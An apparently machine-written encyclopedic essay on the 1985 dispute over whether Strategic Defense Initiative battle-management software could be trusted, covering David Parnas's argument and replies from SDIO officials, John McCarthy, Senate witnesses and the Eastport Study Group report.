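# Official Replies to the Claim That "Star Wars" Software Could Not Be Trusted, and Similar Arguments About AI

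## The missile-defense program and the case against its software

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon better known as "Star Wars", was a United States program to research a defense against nuclear ballistic missiles. President Ronald Reagan set its goal in a speech on 23 March 1983. The United States never built the planned system, which would have linked satellites, sensors, interceptor rockets and beam weapons through a network of computers. The program's software was the subject of a long dispute. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, the computer scientist David Parnas (1985) argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the programs that ran the defense. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office in charge, and its advisers replied that decentralized design, simulation, testing in parts and gradual deployment could give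 people good reason to trust the software. People now make arguments of the same form for releasing AI systems in steps and for relying on engineering to make them safe.

### A defense in layers

Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He then ordered a study of whether technology could do it. James C. Fletcher led the team of more than 50 scientists and engineers. The unclassified summary of the Fletcher study, the Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), is optimistic. The team thought the challenges were great but not insurmountable, and it proposed research that would let a later government decide whether to build a defense. In the largest attack it considered, the enemy launched more than 3,000 missiles at once, carrying over 30,000 warheads.

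The plan followed from how such a missile flies. In the boost phase, intense heat from the engines makes the missile easy for sensors to see, but the phase is short. In the post-boost phase, a small vehicle called the bus separates from the rocket and releases warheads and decoys on different paths. In the midcourse phase, everything coasts above the atmosphere. This phase gives the defense the most time, but warheads are hardest to identify because a cheap decoy can pass for one. In the terminal phase, the objects fall back into the air, which helps to tell warheads from decoys, but the interceptors can protect only a limited area. Destroying missiles early helps the defense most, because each future booster might carry tens of warheads and hundreds of decoys, and destroying one could leave 100 or more fewer objects to deal with in the later phases.

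Fletcher's team therefore wanted several layers of defense. If three layers each let through 10 percent of the warheads that reach them, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, get past all three, which is 30 out of 30,000. This calculation assumes that a later layer performs just as well when an earlier one has failed. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical matters, doubted that. It wrote in *SDI* (1988) that a failure in the boost phase could badly hurt the later phases, even if every layer had its own sensors and weapons.

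### Thirty minutes of battle management

Battle management meant the computing that would combine sensor data, assign weapons to targets and coordinate the defense. It would have to do all this while the missiles were in flight. In *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* (1990), Reginald Adams put the flight time from launch site to target at about 30 minutes.

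A scenario from the Office of Technology Assessment describes the steps in intercepting a missile. An infrared telescope on a satellite detects the hot exhaust of a rising missile. Computers open a "track file" that records the missile's positions, and use it to predict where the missile will be next. They compare the files from two satellites to avoid counting one missile twice. Then they work out which interceptors can reach the missile, assign one, correct its course in flight, determine whether the shot succeeded and, if it did, remove the target from the list. A missile that survives separates into many objects. Each needs its own file, which must be sent to the computers that manage the next phase of the defense.

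An interceptor that flies at 8 kilometers per second needs 250 seconds to cover 2,000 kilometers, and in that time a warhead travels about 1,750 kilometers. The software therefore has to predict the warhead's path and aim far ahead of its last observed position. The attacker may also be shooting at the satellites, so the system must rearrange itself as it loses parts.

The designs then under study left people at most four decisions during that half hour: raising the alert, releasing the weapons, switching to a backup algorithm, and choosing among prepared tactics for the terminal phase.

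Fletcher's team expected the software to be harder to develop than the hardware, and the Department of Defense summary gives its size as on the order of 10 million lines of code. The Navy's AEGIS software for ship combat had about 2 million instructions, though instructions and lines of code are not quite the same unit. In a separate volume on battle management, the team concluded that the job would be far more complex than any software project yet completed, civil or military. Adams reports that some analysts later estimated more than 40 million lines. The critics did not have to persuade the Pentagon that the task was hard, because its own study had already found that.

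### Parnas's resignation and his argument

Doubts about the software were circulating before Parnas made his public. Herbert Lin's *Software for ballistic missile defense* (1985), a working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replaced a widely read February draft whose blunter title asked whether the problem was "insoluble". Jon Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a collection of writings from the period, describes a June 1985 piece for *The Atlantic* as probably the first popular article to present computing as a serious problem for SDI.

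Parnas sat on the SDIO's Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management, later known as the Eastport Study Group, which was to identify the computer-science problems that stood in the way of a working defense. He had researched software engineering for more than 20 years, including over eight years on real-time software for military aircraft, and he had no record of opposing defense work. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays with his letter. *American Scientist* published the essays that autumn. The SDIO disputed his conclusion and began replying the same year.

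In the last essay, he wrote that the SDIO was a poor sponsor of research and that every member of the panel stood to profit if the program continued. The other seven essays deal with software, and their central argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. *Software has too many discontinuous states for a few tests to vouch for the rest.* Traditional engineering relies on continuous mathematics. A small change in the load on a beam makes a small change in how far it bends, so a test at one load tells the engineer something about the loads nearby. Programs give no such assurance, because a tiny change in the input can send the computer down a different path. Nor can anyone try every case. The Office of Technology Assessment cites an estimate by the computer scientist John Shore for a pocket calculator that adds two eight-digit numbers: at one sum per second, a complete test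 would take about 1.3 billion years. (With positive and negative values there are some 4 × 10¹⁶ pairs, and a year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds.) Computer hardware largely escapes the problem because it repeats small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. Software seldom repeats itself. Dividing it into modules makes each module easier to check, but surprises still come from the ways in which modules interact.

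2. *Software becomes reliable through use and correction.* Programmers do not expect their first version to be right, and Parnas observed that they spend at least as long testing and correcting it as they spent writing it. Companies release a program once new errors turn up slowly enough to satisfy the management. In the armed forces the corrections go on in the field: programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Better methods reduce this dependence without ending it. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked Parnas to rebuild a real-time program by the best academic methods, a job for two to four years, and in 1985 the work was still going on. The methods cut the number of errors, but using them well took experience with similar systems, and nobody had experience with a system like SDI. Correction has its own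 hazards, too. Adams reports estimates that removing a known error carries a 5 to 50 percent chance of introducing a new one.

3. *Nobody can fully specify the enemy's behavior.* A program that aims weapons has assumptions about the targets built into it, and an enemy could change the warheads and decoys on the day of battle. The attack would also determine how many objects the computers had to follow and which computers, sensors and links still worked. Designers of programs with strict deadlines usually plan for the worst case; here they could not say what the worst case was. Some software can lose parts and keep going at reduced strength, but Parnas had seen that succeed only under four conditions: past experience shows which failures are likely, components fail rarely and independently of one another, the system has capacity to spare, and a late answer does no lasting harm. He found none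 of them in SDI.

4. *No realistic full test is possible before a war.* Even a minor change to the software of a military aircraft goes through ground tests and then through flights that come close to battle conditions, and bugs still appear in combat. Nobody could stage an attack by thousands of missiles. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed, and added that testing infrared sensors against a sky disturbed by nuclear explosions would break the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The war itself would be over too soon for anyone to repair the program.

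5. *Therefore nobody could justifiably trust the system.* However good the code was, its builders would have no way to know, with any confidence, that they had succeeded.

The argument needs both premises. The telephone network also ran on large programs with countless discontinuous states, and people trusted it because years of heavy use had exposed its faults without doing more harm than its owners could bear. An objection based only on the number of states would therefore apply to the telephone network too. SDI differs because its software could not be corrected through use in the same way. There would be no earlier wars to reveal its faults and no second attempt if it failed.

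The weakest part of the argument is probably the word "only" in Parnas's own version of the second premise, that software becomes reliable only through such corrections in the field. He supports this with long experience and well-chosen cases but does not prove it. Another way to gain confidence in the software before it was used in a war would answer his argument, and his opponents spent most of their effort looking for one.

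Parnas sometimes went further, writing that many computer scientists believed such systems could not be built, and that he could not do the job himself even with all the resources he wanted. His premises support this claim less well than the claim that the software could not be trusted. By luck or skill, a team might produce software that would work perfectly when needed, but the argument about trust would still stand because nobody would have known beforehand that it would work. A successful reply therefore has to show how somebody could know. The argument also demands extremely high confidence in the defense because Reagan's goal was to make nuclear weapons obsolete, and a more modest aim might require less.

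### Errors and trust

The critics were claiming much more than that the code would contain errors. The Office of Technology Assessment found that critics and supporters agreed any program of this size would have some. In a 1987 letter that the Office quotes, Parnas called error statistics "excellent diversions". Counting errors would rank a program with thousands of faults that only misspell words on a screen below one with a single fault that makes every interceptor chase the same decoy.

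The central questions are whether the system might fail badly and whether anyone can tell in advance. The Office defined such a "catastrophic" failure as performance at 10 percent or less of what the designers expected, a threshold it admitted was arbitrary. By that standard, a defense meant to stop 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped 1,000 or fewer. A system is *trustworthy*, as the term is used here, if there are good grounds for confidence, before anyone needs it, that it will not fail badly. Trustworthy software can still contain many errors, and even error-free software is untrustworthy if nobody can know that it is error-free. The reply that all software has bugs and people use it anyway therefore answers only the weaker claim, that the software would contain errors.

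Lin made a similar case to a wide readership in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, published in Scientific American in December 1985. Its summary concludes, more cautiously than Parnas did, that developing reliable software for such a defense "may be impossible". In another article, for *Technology Review*, Lin asked how much confidence Americans should have in a system too complex for any one person to understand, which nobody could certify as free of errors or test in operation. His answer, as Adams quotes it, "might be" very little. Of these problems, the lack of certification would trouble Parnas least, since he did not expect anyone to certify a large program as free of errors. The two agree most clearly that the system could not be tested in operation.

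### Remedies that Parnas rejected

Three of the essays discuss techniques that other people hoped would make the project work. One was artificial intelligence, a term Parnas thought covered two different things. Some researchers meant any program that solves a problem that used to require human intelligence. He admired some of this work but found no general technique in it that would apply to missile defense. Others meant rule-based programming, in which programmers ask human experts for their rules of thumb and encode the answers. He considered this dangerous because people's rules turn out to be inconsistent and incomplete, programmers add another rule whenever a case goes wrong, and eventually nobody can predict what the program will do. Parts of SDI also had no experts to ask. He doubted that any human could look at objects in ballistic flight and reliably pick out the warheads.

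Another hope was automatic programming, in which a person writes down what the software should do and a computer produces the program. Parnas had heard this promise throughout his career. He thought the phrase had always meant programming in a somewhat higher-level language than programmers were using at the time, and he expected correspondingly modest gains.

The third was program verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The programs he had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines, while the Fletcher estimate was at least 20,000 times that. He also knew of no way to prove that a program would behave correctly when unknown pieces of hardware had failed and some of the input data were wrong, and a defense under attack would have to run under those conditions.

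Apart from the problem of size, automatic programming and verification both start from a specification, and Parnas held that nobody could write a trustworthy one for SDI. Even a flawless proof would show only that the program met a specification that might be wrong. He was judging the tools of 1985, but he added that he did not expect 20 more years of research to make the system buildable.

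## The first official replies in 1985

The Pentagon first answered Parnas in the newspaper story that made his resignation public. For *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (*The New York Times*, 12 July 1985), Charles Mohr (1985) interviewed Commander James Offutt, the SDIO's deputy director for battle management. Parnas had addressed his resignation letter to Offutt, who conceded a good deal of it, saying it was "probably true" that current ways of writing programs would not be reliable. He added that SDI was a research program and that the office had asked Parnas and his colleagues to look for new ways. The goal was realistic testing, and Offutt was convinced that computer simulation could provide it.

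Over the next five months, other officials, members of the Pentagon's panels and one famous outsider also replied. They relied on four arguments: SDI was only research, no theorem proved the software impossible, simulation could replace testing in a real war, and large programs had worked before.

### Research into new methods

Offutt had a fair answer to anyone who wanted SDI stopped merely because nobody yet knew how to write its software, since the purpose of research is to find out. His answer to Parnas was weaker. Parnas had already considered the methods that researchers were proposing and explained why he expected each to fall short, and Offutt named no method that Parnas had overlooked. It mattered whether the research could plausibly succeed, because the SDIO hoped to spend $33 billion over six years on research and component tests.

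Major Simon Worden, also of the SDIO, did say how the software would be written, in remarks that Lin quoted in *Technology Review*. Worden said that no human programmer could do the job, so the office would develop artificial intelligence to write the software, and AI would have to debug it too. The SDIO's own advisers were giving up on that idea the same summer. The computer scientist Jim Horning spent 13 August with the panel that Parnas had left, and described the visit in *RISKS-1.2* (1985), an issue of RISKS Forum, an online digest about the dangers of computer systems. By his account, the members accepted that existing techniques could not produce the software envisaged in the Fletcher study, and that adding AI, automatic programming and program verification would not be enough.

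The panel's members had not concluded that the job was hopeless. They wondered whether they could change the problem into one that software could solve, perhaps by letting software concerns shape the rest of the system. One member, Richard Lipton of Princeton, asked how critics could call the panel's proposal impossible before the panel knew what it would propose. His question was a good reply to objections about a particular design, but Parnas based his main premises on the job itself. Under any design, the enemy would choose the form of the attack, and nobody could rehearse it in full.

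Horning thought well of the members. He believed that if five or ten billion dollars could buy a solution, they would probably find it, and that if not, they would eventually recognize that. They saw their task as working out what the government would need to know in the early 1990s to decide about deployment later in that decade. Given that task, the research reply is a reasonable argument for looking for trustworthy software, because the government could still decide not to deploy, but it gives no reason to expect the search to succeed.

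Some members of the panel believed that a budget of this size could overcome any technical problem. Horning gave them two reasons for doubt. First, a lack of first-rate people was limiting software research more than a lack of money, so a sudden large increase in funds would at first slow the work by turning researchers into administrators. Second, every tenfold increase in a program's size seemed to bring a new set of dominant problems, so success with million-line prototypes would not guarantee success with ten million lines. He argued that the panel would learn much only from a full-scale, fully working prototype. If he was right, the research could not settle the question without the expense of building something very like the system itself.

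### No theorem against it

John McCarthy of Stanford, a founder of artificial intelligence and the designer of the programming language Lisp, held no office in SDI but defended it as a private supporter. Robert Jastrow, one of the program's main scientific defenders, suggested that he write to Congress, and McCarthy later reported sending letters to three members. His drafts from that summer survive, but they are rough and he kept changing them, so they are better evidence of how he reasoned than of a settled position.

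In *Computing for SDI* (1985), his working notes from late July, McCarthy made his central claim that no principle of computer science limits the size of the programs that people can make reliable. He granted that it is difficult to make a big program reliable without testing it repeatedly in all situations. A draft letter of 31 July (McCarthy, 1985) was more combative. He wrote that the critics were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI, and he acknowledged the difficulty only in a closing remark that the computer problems would probably be challenging. A week later, in *Statement on SDI* (1985), he accused them more mildly of exaggerating the relevance of what they knew.

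The August draft responds to a claim that Anthony Ralston had actually made. It quotes him telling the journal *Science* that software problems doomed the system and that nobody had any prospect of writing 10 million correct lines of code in the foreseeable future. McCarthy was right that no principle of computer science establishes this. Ralston had also set the wrong standard, since a system can work with many incorrect lines.

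McCarthy's argument does not address what Parnas actually claimed. Parnas replied, in messages that the RISKS Forum reprinted, that McCarthy was criticizing a paper he had not read. Parnas was defending "a much weaker and safer position", that people cannot know that such a program has been debugged. He did claim fundamental reasons for this, namely that the mathematical functions describing a large program's behavior have no short representation and that nobody can be sure the specification is right. McCarthy's mistake was understandable, because press reports stressed impossibility and Parnas had sometimes written that way himself.

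McCarthy had also weakened his charge of incompetence. In a post on a Stanford bulletin board on 14 August, he doubted that even one published paper purported to establish such limits, but added that he was not familiar with the literature on software engineering. In the same post, he took no position on whether SDI was feasible, though he hoped it was. He also broadened his claim, writing that nobody could invoke computer science to call the task "impossible or impractical".

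Gary Martins, who worked at a software company, replied that McCarthy's point about mathematical impossibility was right, "even if rather trivial", but that practicality was an empirical matter. Martins had the stronger argument. It is also mathematically possible for a coin to land heads a thousand times in a row, but that is no reason to expect it. To judge whether a team can produce trustworthy missile defense software, we have to look at what teams have achieved on comparable projects, which is the kind of evidence Parnas had offered.

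By September, McCarthy was more careful. In a statement in RISKS Forum's *RISKS-1.10* (1985), he said he thought programmers could write and verify the software if the physics allowed a good defense, but that it would be quite difficult. He expected computer-checked proofs to play some role. He also wanted the builders to work out which bugs would be most serious, put the most effort into those, and have many people go over the critical parts.

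In the same statement, McCarthy came close to conceding Parnas's point. He was answering the fear that the Soviet Union might attack before the defense was ready. One reason not to worry, he thought, was that perhaps nobody could be sure SDI worked, even if it worked very well. Parnas had raised this uncertainty as an objection to SDI. It might restrain an attacker, but it would also deny the defenders the confidence they needed to give up their own missiles.

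### Simulated battles and programs for emergencies

Offutt and McCarthy both turned to simulation because they rejected the idea that only a nuclear war could test the software. McCarthy observed that many programs already deal with emergencies too dangerous or expensive to stage, and that programmers have ways to make such programs reliable. This is probably the best argument in his drafts, since people need grounds to trust these programs before the emergency comes. His only example was the telephone system, which is not mainly for emergencies.

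Martin Moore, a software analyst who worked for RCA at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, gave a better example in the RISKS Forum. He had written most of the central software for the system at Cape Canaveral that destroys missiles when they stray toward populated areas. Nobody would blow up a missile just to test the system, but a failure to destroy one could kill thousands of people, and a false command could destroy a space shuttle. Moore thought the risk of failure was acceptably low, though he did not claim that failure was impossible.

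His example refutes the broadest version of the critics' claim, that people can never reasonably rely on software before its worst case has happened. It is less clear how far the example applies to SDI, which would have lacked two advantages of the Cape Canaveral system. That system tracks American missiles that are launched from a known place and not designed to deceive it, and routine launches presumably test much of the system short of the final command. Moore concluded only that Parnas had done "an invaluable service" in making the problem public, and that software engineers now had to solve it.

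McCarthy wrote that simulated attacks could be more complex and more stressful than a real one. That is true, but a harder version of the expected attack may still leave out an unexpected one. Proofs have a similar weakness. In his July notes, McCarthy wrote that verifying the software would require the simulated environment to be written as another program, and that the defense would have to adapt to uncertainty in the models of the enemy's weapons. Such a proof depends on a model of the enemy and cannot show that the model is wrong. Mathematical checking would find many mistakes in the program, but it would not answer Parnas's complaint about the specification.

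### The Senate hearings

In the autumn the dispute moved to Congress. The record of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Strategic Defense Initiative* hearings shows that a subcommittee met on five days between 30 October and 5 December 1985. Its chairman was Senator John Warner, whose address appears in McCarthy's July notes. The Los Angeles Times, in *Budget Limits ‘Star Wars,’ Pentagon Says* (1985), reported that on the first day "three leading computer scientists", whom it did not name, disputed critics' claim that software errors, such as the accidental firing of a weapon, could set off a full-scale nuclear response. Parnas's central worry was instead that the defense might fail when the country needed it.

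Frederick Brooks, a professor at the University of North Carolina who had earlier worked on IBM's operating systems, made the bluntest statement in support of the software. Adams quotes him from the hearing record, without giving the day, as saying "I see no reason why we could not build" the kind of software SDI required with the software engineering of the time. Brooks went further than Offutt, who had thought current techniques probably inadequate.

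Brooks's opinion deserves weight because few people knew more about large software projects, but his own writings make it harder to see how the first working version could be trusted. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) quotes his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, where he wrote that the first system built is "barely usable" in most projects. He advised managers to plan to throw it away and build another. This is sound advice when people can use the first version enough to learn what is wrong with it, but a missile defense system would have had that kind of use only in an attack.

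Parnas testified before the subcommittee on 3 December. Michael Gordon (1985) reported the session for *The New York Times* in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*. Parnas said that the software would be vulnerable to catastrophic failure, that opportunities to test it realistically would be very limited, and that his criticisms applied to decentralized designs as well as centralized ones. Two members of the Pentagon's panels answered him: Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, and Danny Cohen, who chaired the Eastport Study Group.

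Buchsbaum said that some critics were demanding perfect software, when a large system could compensate for errors. He cited the American telephone network, which worked well despite occasional small failures. "The network as a whole is more reliable than its individual components", he told the senators. Adams reports that Buchsbaum wanted to ask whether engineers could design the whole battle-management system to be robust in an environment full of errors, rather than whether its software could be error-free. He believed that the telephone network had already demonstrated most, if not all, of the essential attributes of such a system.

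Buchsbaum's reply was better than those of the summer. He accepted that the programs would contain errors and based trust on the behavior of the whole system, which Parnas had said could not be trusted. His argument therefore depends on how much the telephone network has in common with a missile defense.

### The telephone network as a precedent

McCarthy had been using the same example since July, but his figures changed. In his working notes, he said AT&T's electronic switching program was about as long as the 10 million instructions expected for SDI. By the letter of 31 July, he said it had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections between nodes, compared with an estimated 4,500 interconnections for SDI. He gave no source for the AT&T figures. The comparison also seems inconsistent with another passage in the notes, where he called the computer requirements for SDI "completely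 unknown" and said the figure of 10 million was as good or bad as any other.

If the figures are right, they show that organizations can build very large programs that work, and anyone who denied that was mistaken. Henry Spencer of the University of Toronto made the point forcefully in the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), an online forum on weapons and arms control. He wrote that the worldwide telephone system was far more complex than anything else people had ever built. But he added that the experience did not necessarily carry over to SDI, and mentioned in passing that the telephone system had run for many years before software played any significant part in it.

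Telephone companies brought in electronic switching exchange by exchange, connecting each new switch to a network that already worked. Customers then tested it every day. When engineers repaired a failure, the next day's calls would show whether the repair had worked. Users therefore came to trust the network in the way Parnas had described.

The example counts against him only if it shows that people had good reason to trust the software *before* they used it. McCarthy seems to have seen this, because he insisted that the AT&T program "worked well from the moment it was put into operation" and had never been tested "in battle". The evidence is against McCarthy here. Adams quotes a letter to Congress from people who designed and maintained such systems at Bell Laboratories. They wrote that, despite rigorous tests, new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the telephone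 network. They were in a much better position to know than McCarthy, and they worked for the same laboratory as Buchsbaum.

Even if the system had worked perfectly on its first day, that would not have shown that anyone could have known beforehand that it would. McCarthy wrote in his August draft that some large software projects had failed and some had succeeded. Without a war, it was hard to tell which kind SDI was.

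Parnas told the senators that the telephone network, unlike SDI, had been used extensively and did not have to work against an enemy trying to make it fail. According to Adams, he also told them that engineers can build reliable software when they know all the requirements and can control and predict what the software does. They could do this for telephones, but Soviet strategy and tactics would set part of the requirements for SDI.

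The consequences of failure differ too. In the Arms-Discussion Digest, Barry Shein of Boston University passed on stories from a friend who had developed software at Bell in the 1970s. A caller cut off at a pay phone in Manhattan could not know that 25,000 other calls had dropped at the same moment. The caller redialed, and by then a backup system had usually taken over. The anecdote is secondhand, but it points to a weakness in the precedent. The network had a reputation for reliability partly because users could not see the extent of its failures and could easily recover from them.

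OTA later compared the telephone system with SDI on seven characteristics of dependable software, in a table that Adams reprints. The telephone system had all of them: extensive use, a predictable environment, minor consequences of failure, stable requirements, a well-understood predecessor, a simple design and disciplined development. SDI lacked the first five, and OTA marked the last two as unknown. Spencer would presumably have disputed the verdict on simplicity. Some of these characteristics matter more than others here, though the table does not rank them. A well-understood predecessor would have helped the builders of SDI, but telephone engineers could learn from their mistakes only because their system was used extensively and the consequences of failure were tolerable.

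Buchsbaum's claim about the whole network holds up better in this comparison than McCarthy's claim about the program. A network can route calls around a broken switch, and a defense might assign a target to another satellite. But enough of the other parts must still be working, and parts that share a design error may fail together, as happened in January 1990, when a single software fault disrupted AT&T's long-distance service.

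McCarthy appealed more broadly to experience in a draft of 24 December, which has the same title as the August one, *Statement on SDI* (1985). Hardware, he wrote, had caused far more failures in the space program than software had, so there was room to spend more on software if SDI needed it. He admitted that his impressions came from newspapers, and he proposed a survey to find out what share of failures, delays and costs in earlier systems was due to software. The proposal was sensible, and better than the argument from missing theorems, but the survey would mostly have covered failures in systems that people had been able to run and correct.

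Cohen, the other witness against Parnas on 3 December, told the senators that critics had turned to software because progress in sensors and other technologies had undercut their older objections. Even if this was true of some critics, it has no bearing on whether Parnas was right. Cohen expected no breakthroughs in software, but he thought engineers could build the necessary software without them. In July Offutt had been counting on new programming methods, whereas Cohen's panel, which reported in December, looked to the system architecture and advised the SDIO to choose one whose software people could build and test.

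## The Eastport Study Group report

That advice is the core of the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), which the panel gave the SDIO's director in December. At about 70 pages, it is the fullest official reply to the critics from that year. The members thought engineers could produce trustworthy software for a missile defense. But they agreed with Parnas on more points than the public quarrel suggested, and they rejected the designs the SDIO's contractors had shown them.

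### The members and their task

The panel had eight members after Parnas left. Danny Cohen, the chairman, worked at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Richard Lipton of Princeton, Charles Seitz of the California Institute of Technology and Alan Smith of Berkeley taught computer science. Richard Lau and David Mizell were scientific officers at the Office of Naval Research, Bijoy Chatterjee worked for the company ESL, and William MacLaren, a retired Air Force major general, was a vice president of V. Gerber Associates. In the report, the members thanked Parnas and several other outside experts, particularly Victor Vyssotsky, who had been responsible for the software of SAFEGUARD, an American missile defense system of the 1970s.

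The SDIO had asked the panel to devise an "appropriate" computing and communications response to the battle-management problem and to recommend research to put it into practice. That wording implies that an appropriate response exists. The members were free to answer that none did, but most of their report is the plan the SDIO had asked for.

The panel met for 17 days in the summer of 1985. Between meetings, members ran small computer simulations, visited contractors and consulted specialists. All of the panel's group discussions were unclassified. Its first reading assignment was the Fletcher study's volume on battle management, which the members admired, though they eventually rejected its example design.

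### A favorable conclusion with a condition

The panel concluded that engineers could develop the technology needed for the computers and the battle-management software "within the next several years". This is a weaker claim than the one Brooks made to the Senate that autumn, when he said that the software engineering of the time was good enough. But the panel came close to his position in its chapter on software, where it told the SDIO to design the whole system around software that programmers could write and test with existing methods. Otherwise, the project would have to wait for researchers to solve an open problem. The two statements are compatible if the panel meant that better tools and faster computers would help but that the project must not depend on a new way of programming.

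The panel's conclusion depended on the system architecture, meaning how designers divide a system into parts and what each part needs from the others. It held that feasibility was "much more sensitive" to the architecture than to the choice of programming technique. The members believed that software technology was coming up against fairly inflexible limits on how complex a program could be and still be reliable. They therefore preferred to make the programming easier by choosing an unconventional system that could use ordinary software, rather than a conventional one that needed radical new software. The panel recommended a decentralized architecture, in which small groups of satellites would act mostly on what they could observe themselves, even if that meant wasting some shots.

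This reversed the position Offutt and Worden had taken in the summer. The panel advised the office to stop looking to new programming methods to solve the problem and to change the weapons system instead.

The panel foresaw that budget considerations would make this advice hard to follow. Even the highest estimates put the software at no more than a few percent of the cost of the whole defense, with sensors and weapons making up nearly all the rest. A manager could therefore seem to save a great deal by buying fewer weapons and writing cleverer programs to coordinate them. Software experts could object that such programs would be too complex to trust, but they had no way to put a dollar figure on that objection, so the panel expected the apparent savings to prevail. It asked the SDIO to adopt a policy in advance of always choosing the simplest software design, and warned that the country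 might otherwise get a "cheaper" system that did not work.

### The "applique approach"

An appliqué is a decoration sewn onto finished cloth. Fletcher's team had used the word for the usual way of buying weapons, in which the armed forces choose the weapons first and add the software that controls them afterward. The team had warned that it would not work for missile defense. The panel agreed and found that contractors were using this approach anyway.

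Ten contractors had carried out studies early in 1985 for the first phase of an SDIO project on system architecture. Several presented their work to the panel, and the SDIO said that these studies were among the best, though not necessarily the best, and that they represented the range of approaches. The panel found that the contractors had designed around the sensors and weapons and paid only "lip service" to the software. The contractors expected battle management to take up less than five percent of the total cost, so they assumed that it could not affect the design much. They modeled the computing closely on an example in the Fletcher study, although Fletcher's team had cautioned that it was not a design manual. In that example, every sensor and weapon has all the information that might be relevant to it, and the system keeps a central file on every object in flight.

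The SDIO was partly to blame. Nobody had written a military operational requirement, the document in which the armed forces state what they need a system to do, and the contractors seem to have used the Fletcher volume as a substitute. The SDIO had also put system architecture and battle management in separate parts of the organization. The panel quoted Conway's Law, which Brooks had discussed in *The Mythical Man-Month*. According to this rule, organizations tend to design systems that copy their own lines of communication. If the people who choose the weapons seldom talk to the people who plan the software, the system's design will probably reflect that separation.

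The panel wrote that most of the proposed architectures, including the Fletcher study's model, had enough sensors and weapons in the right places, but that it did not consider them feasible because they required excessively sophisticated software and could not be tested adequately. So within six months of Parnas's resignation, the SDIO's remaining advisers largely agreed with him about the designs that contractors were proposing, though they disagreed with him about designs that did not yet exist.

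To find better designs, the panel wanted the SDIO to reverse the usual order by developing battle management first and treating the weapons and sensors as "peripherals", the word for devices such as printers that attach to a computer. The members expressed a "firm conviction" that the range of possible designs was vast and included some that would be effective, affordable and testable. Later they went further and said they had concluded that feasible architectures exist. They held that people could build a trustworthy system by choosing simple designs even if they are not the most efficient, decentralizing so that tests of a small part give evidence about the whole, and building components in different ways so that they do not all share the same error.

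The panel presented these principles but no complete design that followed them. It also wrote that no analytical method could determine whether the software for a given architecture was feasible, and that people's predictions on the subject were fairly accurate only when they had already built something quite similar. Nobody had built anything quite similar to SDI, so by the panel's own standard, its claim that feasible architectures exist was an educated guess by well-qualified people.

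The research plan fits that reading better than the main conclusion does, because it is sensible advice for people who do not yet know whether the software is feasible. The panel recommended that the SDIO pay for several competing prototypes of the battle-management software, each starting at about 25 person-years of work, and test them against increasingly realistic simulated attacks. It wanted contractors to feel free to report that their first approach had failed or that the SDIO had posed the wrong problem, and the office to be willing to start over. Even a successful prototype would give only approximate information, because a much larger version might run into entirely new problems. Horning had given the members the same warning in August.

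### What the panel conceded

The Eastport Study Group fully agreed with the critics that software of this size would contain errors, as all useful complex systems do. It therefore saw the designers' task as minimizing errors and then tolerating those that remained. The group distinguished critical errors from non-critical ones and gave the space shuttle as an example. Errors in the shuttle's software became famous when they delayed launches, but the shuttle had never encountered an error in the critical code for ascent and descent.

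The example is less reassuring for missile defense than for the shuttle. The Office of Technology Assessment described one of those delays. Four identical computers on the shuttle ran the same program and voted on critical calculations, while a fifth ran a different program as a backup. Before an early launch, the backup could not synchronize with the other four, and NASA postponed the flight for a day. The fault arose from the arrangement meant to protect the shuttle from faults. It did no harm because NASA could wait, whereas a missile defense would have to work when an attack came.

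The panel expected no breakthrough that would let anyone write "10 million lines of error-free code", and it did not think that artificial intelligence, automatic programming or program verification would be enough on their own. Parnas had rejected the same three remedies. The panel still saw limited uses for mathematical proof, such as checking the small, critical piece of code that releases the weapons, but it thought keeping such code simple from the start was more important. It also doubted whether better methods would reach the people who needed them, because many of the Pentagon's biggest software contractors were, it wrote, "literally decades behind the state of the art".

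The panel's third large concession was that nobody could ever carry out a full-scale test of a strategic defense "short of a war". It added that nobody could fully test America's offensive missiles either, and it hoped to judge the defense the same way as the missiles, by testing its parts.

The members also admitted that nobody could yet state the requirements. They called the problem imprecise "in the best sense", meaning that the goal was clear and researchers could explore many ways to reach it. They saw each prototype as a draft of the specification, which its builders could revise when a simulated battle exposed a mistake. This answers Parnas's third premise, that nobody can fully specify the enemy's behavior, better than anything the SDIO had offered in the summer. But it deals mainly with the part of the specification that designers can discover for themselves. The rest depends on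 what the enemy does, and repeated revision helps with that only if the people inventing the simulated attacks anticipate it.

The panel said that some matters of strategy were beyond its expertise, such as how far to consider attacks on the defense system itself. These attacks were central to Parnas's case. The panel wanted a system that could keep working after it lost satellites, and it urged the SDIO to spend heavily on "red teams" that would invent attacks. But it declared the software feasible without settling how hard an enemy would try to disable the computers that ran it.

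### Where the panel parted from Parnas

The panel's remaining disagreement with Parnas was narrow and concerned his second premise, that software becomes reliable only through use and correction. The panel thought that, with the right architecture, people could learn enough from testing small parts to trust the whole system.

Parnas and the panel even agreed about why large programs surprise their builders. Parnas blamed the ways in which modules interact. The panel similarly observed that an operating system, the program that manages a computer's other programs, may appear to work perfectly under a light load, then fail when a heavier load produces unexpected combinations of delays and faults. Parnas thought this was inherent in large software, while the panel thought it resulted from close coordination, which designers could largely avoid. The dispute therefore depends on whether a defense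 can do without most of that coordination and still be useful. Parnas had already told the Senate that decentralizing would not answer his criticisms.

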